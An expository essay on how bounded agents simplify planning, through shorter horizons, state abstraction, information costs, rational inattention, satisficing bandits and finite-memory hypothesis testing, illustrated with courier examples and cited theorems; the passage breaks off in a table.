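In the hardest problems, shortening the horizon can't greatly reduce the amount of data an agent needs. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves that an agent that plans with the evaluation discount factor gets within ε of the optimum, with probability 1 − δ, from a number of observations proportional to:

S · A · ln(S · A / δ) / [(1 − γₑ)³ · ε²]

ε is the permitted loss, with rewards between 0 and 1. The paper also proves that no method that decides in advance which observations to collect can improve on this by more than a constant factor in every problem. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, had obtained similar results for several kinds of problems in which the agent is judged by its average reward per step. There too, the agent could use its estimated model without tuning the horizon. For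 another class of average-reward problems, though, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* gets its optimal result by planning with a tuned discount factor.

These theorems are compatible with the earlier experiments because they concern the worst problems and agents with plenty of data. A short horizon could still help in typical problems when data is scarce. With ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives about 1.2 million observations, multiplied by an unspecified constant, for a loss of at most 10 with 95% confidence. Jiang and colleagues' agents had between 50 and 500 observations.

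Designers of agents that learn from recorded data usually use the model to predict only a few steps at a time, because its errors build up. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) challenge this practice in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They trained simulated robots using a hundred learned models, and continued each predicted sequence until the models' predictions of the next step differed too much. Many sequences ran for 64 to 512 steps. On twelve data sets for walking and running, the average score was 80.1 when the limit was set to the largest difference found anywhere in the data, and 22.5 with a stricter limit that cut the sequences short. They had tuned the other settings for the longer sequences, which may exaggerate the gap between the scores.

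The short sequences failed because each had to end with an estimate of all later rewards, and these estimates tended to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, such an estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but less than 1% after 500. Jiang and colleagues' agent gives later rewards less weight, whereas these agents replaced them with an estimate. A short horizon therefore protects an agent from errors in its model only if whatever it uses in place of later rewards is more reliable than the model.

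Long sequences didn't suit every data set. The method was among the best in 10 of 18 cases where the data was poor or covered a moderate range of behaviour, but in only 3 of 15 where the data was better and covered a narrow range. A model's accuracy over a single step also doesn't show how far ahead it can be trusted. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on one navigation task, and the version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst for long-range planning.

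Ni and colleagues' approach also gives reason to doubt the premise of certainty-equivalence planning, that an agent must commit to one estimate. The agent could instead consider every plausible model, weigh each by its probability, and choose the policy with the best average result, taking into account what it would learn along the way. With the right probabilities, such an agent would have no reason to shorten its horizon. But finding that policy exactly is intractable in realistic tasks, and even the approximate version needed a hundred models and careful tuning. For an agent that can plan with only one model and has little data, a shorter horizon may well be the best available choice.

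## Finding a route with most of the map left out

Besides shortening its horizon, an agent can simplify its problem by leaving variables out. Suppose a courier plans routes with ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is raining and whether a certain bridge is open. These make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If the courier keeps only three variables, there are 2³ = 8.

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s of the full problem to an abstract state φ(s). In the courier's case, φ deletes seven of the ten answers, so each abstract state stands for 128 full ones. The courier finds the best policy for the eight abstract states and takes the same action in all 128 full states that share an abstract state. The resulting loss depends on which seven answers φ deletes.

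### What a variable is worth

Route A pays a courier 10 on a dry day and nothing in the rain, while route B always pays 6. It rains on 30% of days. A courier who checks the weather takes A on dry days and B on wet ones, and earns an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 a trip. A courier who doesn't check does best by always taking A, which averages 7. Checking therefore adds 1.8 a trip. If it costs more than that, the courier does best by always taking A without checking.

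For any variable X that affects the reward R(a, X) of an action a:

value of observing X = E[max over a of R(a, X)] − max over a of E[R(a, X)]

The agent chooses after seeing X in the left-hand term and before seeing it in the right-hand one. If it rained on only 5% of days, observing whether it rains would be worth 0.3 a trip. The value peaks at 2.4 when it rains on 40% of days, where the two routes do equally well on average. Above 40% the value falls, because the courier would usually take B anyway.

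Knowing the colour of the courier's van doesn't help the courier choose a route, since it doesn't affect the pay. Knowing whether it will rain wouldn't help either if rain cut the pay on route A to 7 instead of 0. The courier would earn less on wet days, but A would be the best route in any weather.

Judging variables one at a time can be misleading. Suppose roadworks are equally likely to be on the north or south side of a street, and so is the customer. Route A pays 10 if they are on opposite sides and 0 if they are on the same side, and B still pays 6. A courier who knows only one of the two locations gives A an even chance, takes B and earns 6, the same as with no information. A courier who knows both earns 8 on average. Each variable is worthless alone, but the pair is worth 2. (A variable that nobody has thought of can't be priced this way at all.)

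### What merged states have in common

When a problem has many steps, merging states also affects the agent's estimates of what comes later. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five kinds of abstraction by what the merged states share. The same three researchers summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*:

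| What merged states share | Does planning with them always give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| The rewards of each action and the chances of what follows | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | No |

Each row allows at least as much merging as the row above it. For example, suppose route A is worth 0 in rain and 3 in snow, and route B is worth 6 in both. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can merge rain with snow, because the best action is B either way, but one that preserves the value of every action can't, because A's value differs.

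In the last row, planning with the merged states may not find the best action in every state, even though an agent that knew those actions would need nothing else. Suppose a courier at the depot can drive to a shop at a cost of 2 or to a warehouse at a cost of 1. At either address, the best action is to hand over the parcel, which pays 10 at the shop and 4 at the warehouse. Driving to the shop is therefore worth 8, and driving to the warehouse 3.

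If the courier merges the two addresses and gives them equal weight, handing over the parcel appears to yield 7 at both. The shop then seems worth 5 and the warehouse 6, so the courier picks the warehouse and loses 5. The optimal policy, "drive to the shop, then hand over the parcel", doesn't require the courier to tell the addresses apart, but the courier can't discover it from the merged model.

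Walsh and colleagues show how much the choice of abstraction matters in a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, each position has 10,000 combinations. If the abstraction must preserve the value of every action, the agent can drop the counter, which leaves 100 combinations per position. If it must preserve only the best action and its value, the agent can drop the colour as well, which leaves one. If it must preserve only the best action, the agent also drops one of the coordinates, and planning then gives a policy that isn't optimal.

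### When states are only nearly alike

In most problems, few states match exactly. Checking whether two states share a best action and its value may also require solving the full problem first, which defeats the purpose. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied what an agent loses by merging states that are merely similar. Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In their main case, the agent merges states s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a:

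|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε

The agent averages the rewards and transition probabilities of the merged states, with any weights, and finds the optimal policy for the resulting model. When it follows this policy in the full problem, its loss from any starting state is at most:

2ε / (1 − γ)²

The bound applies to an MDP with finitely many states, whose averages the agent knows exactly. The proof shows that merging distorts the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent might overrate one action by this amount and underrate another, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the total discounted loss is larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

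With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. For a discount factor of 0.95, merged states must therefore differ by less than 0.025, on a scale where values go up to 20.

The agent can avoid solving the full problem if it compares rewards and transition probabilities instead of values. If these differ by at most ε, and S is the number of states in the full problem, the loss is at most:

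2ε · [1 + γ(S − 1)] / (1 − γ)³

But this bound is far weaker. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.95, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013.

Actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues describe a grid ten squares high and four wide, where the only reward is at the top. All the squares in a row have the same values, so merging each row reduces 40 states to 10 without any loss. In a taxi problem with 626 states, merging didn't reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, and then performance collapsed. A taxi that can't tell crucial states apart never delivers its passenger, so it earns no reward. In random problems with 100 states, the loss grew gradually because many policies were nearly as good as the best.

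The researchers solved each problem before merging its states, so these experiments show how much an agent could leave out, but not whether doing so would save computation.

Like a short horizon, a crude abstraction can help an agent that has little data. A thousand trips provide about one observation for each of 1,024 states, but if the agent merges those states into eight, it has about 125 for each. But the agent usually doesn't know how good an abstraction is, and has to estimate that from data too. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem with statistical tests that weigh the error from merging states against the error from having few observations of each state.

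### Two junctions that look the same

Suppose a courier has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, but the two junctions look identical. This is called aliasing, which means that different states give the agent the same observation. A wrong turn leads back to the same junction, so a courier who always turns left gets stuck at the second junction, and one who always turns right gets stuck at the first.

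A courier who tosses a coin to choose each turn needs two attempts on average to get past each junction, or four turns in all. An even chance is best. Turning left 90% of the time, for example, takes an average of 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11 turns. A courier who can remember having already made a turn needs only two turns, left and then right.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a similar example with three states. An agent that always takes the same action for a given observation never reaches the goal, while one that acts at random is certain to reach it eventually. If the agent could see the full state, it would never need to randomise, because every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. With incomplete observations, a fixed action per observation can fail, so *Learning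 Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) includes random policies among the agent's options.

Randomising doesn't always help. The courier who can't see the rain earns 7 by always taking route A and only 6.5 by tossing a coin. At the junctions, a coin toss helps because the courier can try again after a wrong turn.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* explains that an agent can remember either a fixed number of recent observations or a fixed number of events from any time in the past. If a long, featureless road separated the junctions, a courier who remembered only the last few minutes might forget the first turn, while one who had recorded it would still know what to do.

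An agent can't do some tasks well without memory. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers an agent that bets on whether an event will happen. Suppose the event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another, and the agent faces each equally often. It can win 90% of its bets by remembering which history it has seen, but if it treats them alike, it wins 50% however it bets, which is 44% fewer wins. Nayebi proved more generally that the minimum loss rises with how often the agent confuses such histories and how strongly they favour opposite bets.

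### Which obstacles people notice

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people leave out the right details when they plan a route. Participants moved a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles in positions that changed from maze to maze. Participants could see the whole maze while they planned, so they only had to decide which obstacles to take into account.

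The researchers compared people's choices with an ideal planner that picks the set of obstacles c with the highest value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only the obstacles in c. U(π_c) measures how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step lowers U by 1, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. An obstacle is therefore worth including if knowing about it saves more than one step. An obstacle far from the best route can still be worth including if it blocks a route the planner would otherwise choose.

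In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes each. After every maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the ideal planner's probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, people rated their awareness of it 0.13 higher. The effect was nearly as large when the obstacles disappeared before people started to move (0.12) and when people gave their ratings after planning but before moving (0.11).

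To check that people weren't simply remembering whatever lay close to their path, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered for planning but were far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The ideal planner's choices predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

In two control groups that did no planning, 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and 80 others followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. After the researchers controlled for these groups' answers, the ideal planner still helped predict what the original participants remembered. Its effect on accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but its effects on confidence and awareness fell by more than 60%. Looking at the maze and moving through it probably explain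 much of what people reported noticing, but they explain people's accuracy less well.

In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it, and they tended to reveal the obstacles that the ideal planner would include. Ho and colleagues also tested ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the path and several methods of search. On each of nine measures, removing their own model worsened the predictions the most or second most of any factor.

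This is good evidence that people's simplifications suit the task, but it doesn't explain how people find them. The ideal planner considers all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, solves the maze with only the obstacles in each subset, and tests every solution in the real maze. That takes far more work than planning once with all seven. The researchers say they don't think people do this.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding method. The planner starts to imagine a route with hardly any objects in mind, looks at the part of the scene that the imagined route is approaching, and adds objects that might matter there. It never has to evaluate the objects it leaves out. In their simulations, this planner tracked only a small subset of the objects and still made useful predictions. The planner satisfices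 because it settles for an adequate map.

### How much can be left out

People in the maze experiments had one destination at a time, so they could ignore most of the obstacles. An agent that has to be ready for any destination can't ignore nearly as many. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent good at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do.

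The agent in the theorem pursues goals made up of subgoals in a fixed order, such as collecting a parcel, crossing a bridge and returning to the depot. A goal can offer a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent achieves a goal at least 72% of the time if the best agent would achieve it 80% of the time.

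The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. Anyone who can see which actions it would take for each goal can then estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a bridge is open on 70% of days, and a courier must try to cross it on ten days. Before starting, the courier commits either to at most k successful crossings or to more than k. A courier who always picks the likelier outcome chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. The value of k where the choice changes shows that the bridge is open about 70% of the time, even if the courier never states a probability.

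For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the maximum error is:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, but it can remain ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1%, a perfect agent's model can still be off by 1.4 percentage points for goals of depth 101, so the agent's behaviour may not reveal whether the transition ever happens.

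Short-sighted agents can leave out much more of the map. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the result of its next action, its policy can't be used to narrow down any transition probability usefully, even if it always chooses optimally. A courier who only has to get across the river today needs to know which bridge is more likely to be open, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. A shorter planning horizon can therefore reduce how much an agent needs to know about the world as well as how much it has to compute.

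The researchers tested the theorem in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The result also depends on which goals the agent must achieve. The bets in the proof concern each transition in turn, so an agent must know all the transitions to do well on all of them. Nayebi, who proved a version for agents that randomise and do well only on average, stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

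Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but the goals in that version still refer to the true states. An agent might achieve such a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, an agent that always observes the same thing needs no map.

For an agent with a limited set of tasks, a partial model can be enough. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about agents with a restricted set of aims. Such an agent needs to predict only the results of actions that are likely to achieve what it intends. For instance, a robot arm next to a block has to predict what happens when it picks that block up, but not what happens when it tries to grasp one across the room. In simulated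 tasks with blocks on a table, agents using partial models built with large language models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full models.

However, leaving out the wrong options could make the robot fail. Even with a perfect simulator, it often failed to stack three blocks within its search budget when it had a poor estimate of which actions were worth considering.

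A map that suits current tasks may also be inadequate for later ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a description of the world that is good enough to rank one policy's actions may be useless for a different objective. Walsh and colleagues take the cautious approach of solving several related problems first, then keeping every variable that mattered in at least one of them. The agent may still drop a variable it needs if those problems are few or the new one is unusual.

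## Choosing when only a few bits can be processed

A courier who drops seven of ten variables ignores the same seven at every decision. An agent can instead keep every variable available and process only a little information at each decision. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three bits.

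The information that a decision uses depends on how far it moves the agent from its default. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x from habit or by guessing, and p(x) the probability that it chooses x after thinking. The divergence between the two (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is:

D = Σ p(x) · log₂[ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

The number of bits an agent uses is zero if thinking changes nothing, and positive otherwise. An agent that starts out evenly split between two options and ends up certain has used one bit.

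### A price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, charge the agent for this change. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, that less likely results cost more to reach, and that the cost of two successive steps is the sum of their separate costs. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions. The agent then picks p to maximise:

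Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · ln[ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

Here U(x) is the utility of option x, and a higher β makes information cheaper. Because the logarithm is a natural one, a bit costs 0.693/β. Physicists know expressions of this form as free energy. The best probabilities are:

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution, p\*, maximizes the objective. Solving its formula for U(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times the divergence between p and p\*. The agent's choice of p affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals p\*.

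For two options worth 1 and 0, with an even guess as the default, the rule gives:

| β | Price of a bit | Chance of choosing the better option | Bits used | Utility minus cost of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 99% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first 0.16 bits raise the chance of a correct choice by 23 percentage points, while the last 0.28 bits, which take the agent from β = 3 to certainty, raise it by only 5. With β = 1, processing enough information to be certain would use up 0.69 of the value of a correct choice and leave 0.31, which is less than the agent gets by guessing. At this value of β, an agent that does as well as it can is still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

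An agent with good habits needs less thinking to choose well. If the default probability of choosing the better option is 90%, an agent with β = 1 raises it to 96% by processing only 0.04 bits. If the default probability is 10%, the same agent raises it to only 23%. The agent never chooses an option with a default probability of zero, however good the option is.

Ortega and Braun also apply the rule to sequences of decisions, with a separate β at each step. If β is infinite for the agent's actions and zero for chance events, the agent takes the best action and averages over the events, as in Bellman's equation. If β is instead minus infinity for the environment's moves, the agent plans for the worst case, as a minimax chess program does.

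### Inspecting options until one passes a test

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes a way to follow the rule without computing Z, which seems to require the utility of every option. The agent draws an option at random from its default distribution and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − U\*]), where U\* is the highest utility of any option. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Since it draws options in proportion to p₀(x) and accepts them in proportion to exp(βU(x)), its final choices have exactly the probabilities p(x).

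With β = 3 and the two options above, the better one always passes and the worse one passes 5% of the time, so the agent inspects 1.9 options on average. With a million options, half worth 1 and half worth 0, the average would still be 1.9, because the effort depends on the proportion of good options rather than the total number. If only one in the million were worth 1, the agent would stop after about 20 inspections, almost always with a worthless option. To have an even chance of finding the good one, it would need a β of 13.8 and about half a million inspections.

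This resembles satisficing because the agent stops at the first option that passes. The agent can also inspect many options at once, since it tests each one separately. Under Simon's aspiration level, the same option always gets the same result, but here the agent may reject a good option and then accept a worse one. It also has to know U\*, or at least an upper limit on it. If it sets U\* too low, every option above that level passes automatically, and the agent no longer favors the best of them over the merely good.

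Ortega and Braun illustrate the link to satisficing with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10. The agent draws one ball at a time and puts it back. When it stops, it receives the highest number it has drawn, minus 0.02 for each draw. High numbers are rare, and a 10 comes up on fewer than 2% of draws. They give 35 as the best number of draws. The highest number then averages 9.33, and another draw would raise that average by slightly less than 0.02. The agent stops even though it has only a 48% chance of having seen a 10. The number of draws corresponds to β, because with more draws the agent comes closer to always finding the maximum.

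Stopping at the first good enough draw is better than even the best fixed number of draws, for the same reason that a house seller shouldn't collect a fixed number of offers. On average, an agent that stops at the first 9 or 10 earns 9.33 in 18 draws, while an agent that always draws 35 times earns the same amount. After costs, the first agent keeps 8.97 and the second keeps 8.63.

### Rational inattention

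In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Sims (2003) similarly limited agents by letting their observations influence their actions only through a channel that carries a finite amount of information. Engh (2026) recounts that Sims wanted to explain why economic variables respond slowly to change. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matejka and Wiederholt, 2023) emphasises that these agents can choose what to pay attention to, even though they can't process everything.

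Many later versions replace the fixed limit with a penalty for each bit processed. The choice rule then has the same form as Ortega and Braun's, except that an option's default probability is how often the agent chooses it across all situations.

In the earlier example, the courier chooses between route A, which pays 10 but only on dry days, and route B, which always pays 6. It rains on 30% of days. Suppose each bit of information costs 1. Finding out the weather for certain takes 0.88 bits and leaves the courier an average of 7.92 a trip. The courier does slightly better by checking less carefully, taking A on 97% of dry days and 3% of wet ones, which uses 0.70 bits and leaves an average of 7.96.

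If a bit cost 5, a full check would cost 4.41, far more than the 1.80 it adds to the courier's pay, but a vague impression of the weather would still be worth having. The courier should ignore the weather and always take A only if a bit costs more than about 8. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that such agents may drop some options from consideration, as the courier does with route B at such prices.

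Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students in New York. The students saw screens of 100 red and blue balls, with either 49 or 51 red. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls, so they made mistakes because they didn't want to make the effort. They earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

In one experiment, 28 students chose between a certain 50 points and a second option that paid somewhat less with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51. When 51 balls were red, they took the second option 28% of the time. After the researchers added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, that share rose to 56%. The third option gave the students a reason to look closely, and by doing so they learned when the second one was best. If the amount of attention were fixed, adding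 an option could not make an existing one more popular.

In another experiment, 52 students answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels, ranging from 5 to 95 points per correct answer. Their accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of the students, the answers were consistent with some cost of attention. But a cost proportional to the number of bits processed fits badly, because under it an agent that is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99.99% of the time for 95.

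Averages can mislead here because the task may be harder for some students than for others, but Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. In 221 comparisons, each of one student's accuracy at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and too fast in only 8. The results also count against a fixed capacity, which would not have let students become more accurate for a higher reward.

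### Learning when there are too many options

Information is also scarce when an agent can learn an option's value only by trying it. Suppose there are a million options, each with a fixed value that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After a thousand tries, the agent has at most one chance in a thousand of having tried the best one. Identifying the best option takes about 20 bits, and more if there are more options. Roughly one option in ten is within 0.1 of the best, so identifying the first such option takes only about 4.7 bits, however many options there are.

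Thompson sampling, a popular method for problems of this kind, is designed to find the best option. In each period, the agent draws one possible value for every option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. With a million options, the highest draw nearly always comes from an untried option. The agent therefore keeps trying new options and earns about 0.5 each time, even after it has found one worth 0.99.

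*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) has the agent look for a good enough option instead of the best one. In satisficing Thompson sampling, which Russo and Van Roy first proposed with David Tse in 2017, the agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the first one within a tolerance D of the best. The agent draws a possible value for each option it has already tried and takes the earliest one whose draw meets the standard. If none does, it tries a new option. With D = 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

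As the number of options grows without limit, the expected loss of ordinary Thompson sampling approaches 1/(2(1 − γ)) for a discount factor γ, while the satisficing version loses at most 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the losses are 50 and at most 10, out of a possible 100. A tolerance of 0.1 is enough to keep the satisficing loss within 10. The agent needs ten tries on average to find a satisfactory option and loses about 5 during the search. That option is on average 0.05 below the best, which adds at most another 5 to the loss over all later periods. For γ = 0.9999, the losses are 5,000 and at most 100, out of 10,000.

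Russo and Van Roy also prove a bound for more general problems, including those with noisy rewards:

loss ≤ D/(1 − γ) + √( Γ · I / (1 − γ²) )

I is the information needed to identify the satisfactory option, and Γ measures how much reward the agent gives up per unit of that information. A larger tolerance raises the first term but can lower the second by reducing I.

In one simulation, the agent had 50 periods to choose among 400 advertisements. Each advertisement's reward depended on two yes-or-no features, whose effects it shared with similar advertisements, and on an effect of its own. Over 2,000 runs, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average reward of 1.21 per period, and the ordinary version earned 0.67. A satisficing agent that ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so the agent benefited from generalising as well as from stopping its search early. The short deadline favours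 satisficing, because with enough time ordinary Thompson sampling would find the best advertisement and stay with it.

In these examples, the designer decides what counts as satisfactory. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work this out using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression. The theory gives the fewest bits that can reproduce a signal within a permitted average error. Here, the signal is the unknown environment and the error is the shortfall in reward. At each step, the agent looks for the target that minimises:

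(information needed to identify the target) + β · (expected squared shortfall)

The designer sets only β. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent has no idea which. With information measured in nats, the best target for β = 3 is to be right 95% of the time, which takes 0.72 bits, as in the earlier table. The agent recomputes its target as it learns, so the target reflects what it still doesn't know.

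Arumugam and Van Roy tested this on simulated problems with up to 250 options. With a very low β, the agent chose almost at random, and with a very high β, it behaved like ordinary Thompson sampling. For some values in between, it settled on the best option sooner than Thompson sampling did. An easier target can still lead to the best option if the error it allows is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best options. But the agent's designer doesn't know this gap in advance, and the researchers found the good values of β by trying many. When the agent adjusted β itself, the improvement was clear for yes-or-no rewards but slight for rewards with bell-shaped noise.

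### Whether thinking costs bits

Measuring the effort of processing information in bits treats all information alike, although some distinctions are much harder to make than others. *The Cost of Information* (2018) notes that if all states are equally likely, swapping their labels cannot change a measure based on bits. By such a measure, telling 50 red balls from 51 would take as much effort as telling 41 from 60. Dean and Neligh asked 23 students whether more than 50 balls were red, with up to 20 possible values for the number of red balls. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball by which that number was further from 50. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) cites several other papers that criticise the standard measure for ignoring such differences.

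Russo and Van Roy similarly note that an agent learning by trial and error may give up far more reward for one piece of information than for another, whereas every bit takes the same resources to send over a communication channel. Their Γ accounts for this difference. Ortega and Braun point out that a coin, a door and a train can each store one bit in its position, but a train takes much more energy to turn around. They therefore give each device its own conversion rate between bits and energy. A single rate could work for an agent whose decisions all use the same device, but not for one that sometimes turns coins and sometimes trains.

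The number of bits is an even poorer guide to how much computation a decision takes. Under perfect play, a chess position must lead to a win, a loss or a draw, so the outcome contains at most 1.6 bits, yet finding it may be intractable. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work, while *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* assumes that a single parameter can represent all of an agent's limits. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent needs less experience but more computation. For each decision, it considers 64 possible environments and revises its target up to 100 times, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling needs only one environment.

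The choice of unit also affects which rule is best. Suppose the agent with two options loses c from its payoff for each inspection, instead of a set amount for each bit. If it insists on the better option, it nets 1 − 2c on average. With the random test and β = 3, it nets 0.953 − 1.905c, which is less whenever c is below 0.5. If c is above 0.5, it should take the first option it sees. The random test is therefore never better than both of these rules, although it is optimal when the loss is per bit.

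Ortega and Braun have a partial answer. To avoid a regress of reasoning about the effort of reasoning, they suppose that the agent searches until its resources run out, and that an observer uses β to describe the result. The formula then only has to match the agent's choices, not its actual effort, but it didn't match the choices of many of Dean and Neligh's students. The experiments gave much more support to the broader idea that people weigh accuracy against effort than to the assumption that effort is proportional to bits.

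Bits are the natural measure when the bottleneck is an actual communication channel. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a military outpost has detailed weather readings and transcripts of enemy messages, and a command centre must issue orders based on what the outpost sends. Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum information the outpost must send, on average, to keep the chance of success within D of what a full report would allow.

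## Judging with few memory states, in a fixed world and a changing one

An agent that can take in every observation may still be unable to store what it has learned. Suppose a machine sees endless tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely at the start. The machine must always have a guess about which it is. Someone who wrote down every toss would eventually be almost certain, but the machine has only m memory states. Each state comes with a guess, and after each toss the machine moves to a state that depends on its present state and the result.

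With two states, the machine can remember the last toss and guess accordingly, which is wrong 40% of the time. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run error rate for any number of states. When both possibilities are equally likely at the start, it is:

1 / (1 + r^((m − 1)/2))

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here it is 1.5 for heads and 0.667 for tails. The largest ratio divided by the smallest, r, is 2.25. Five states therefore allow an error rate of 16.5%, and nine allow 3.8%. The error never reaches zero, however many tosses there are, but it falls quickly as states are added. With 36 states, which fit in six bits, the machine could be wrong less than once in a million guesses.

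The proof compares how much time the machine spends in each state with one coin and with the other. If the states are in order of this ratio, neighbouring ratios differ by a factor of at most r, so the first and last differ by at most r^(m−1). If the machine is wrong with probability α for one coin and β for the other, it follows that:

α · β ≥ (1 − α)(1 − β) / r^(m−1)

When the two error rates are equal, the odds of a correct guess are at most r^((m−1)/2) to 1.

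A machine with very little memory can gain nothing from the evidence. Suppose the 0.6 coin is nine times as likely as the other at the start. Always guessing 0.6 is wrong 10% of the time, and no machine with three states can do better. By Hellman and Cover's general formula, four states lower the error to 9.9% and five to 8.3%.

The theorem assumes that the machine's designer knows both probabilities. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends it to cases where an adversary picks the probabilities from two known sets. The paper's machine needs at most one extra state to match the best possible worst-case error.

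### Staying put at the extremes

A simple design arranges the states in a row and moves up one after heads and down one after tails, stopping at the ends. It guesses 0.6 in the upper half, 0.4 in the lower half, and either in the middle. With five states, this machine is wrong 27.5% of the time because it spends too long near the middle, where its guesses are poor.

Hellman and Cover's machine moves in the same way but rarely leaves the two extreme states. When a toss points away from the extreme, the machine moves only with a small probability δ, and otherwise ignores the toss. For the two coins, the long-run error rates are:

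| States | δ = 1 (simple design) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
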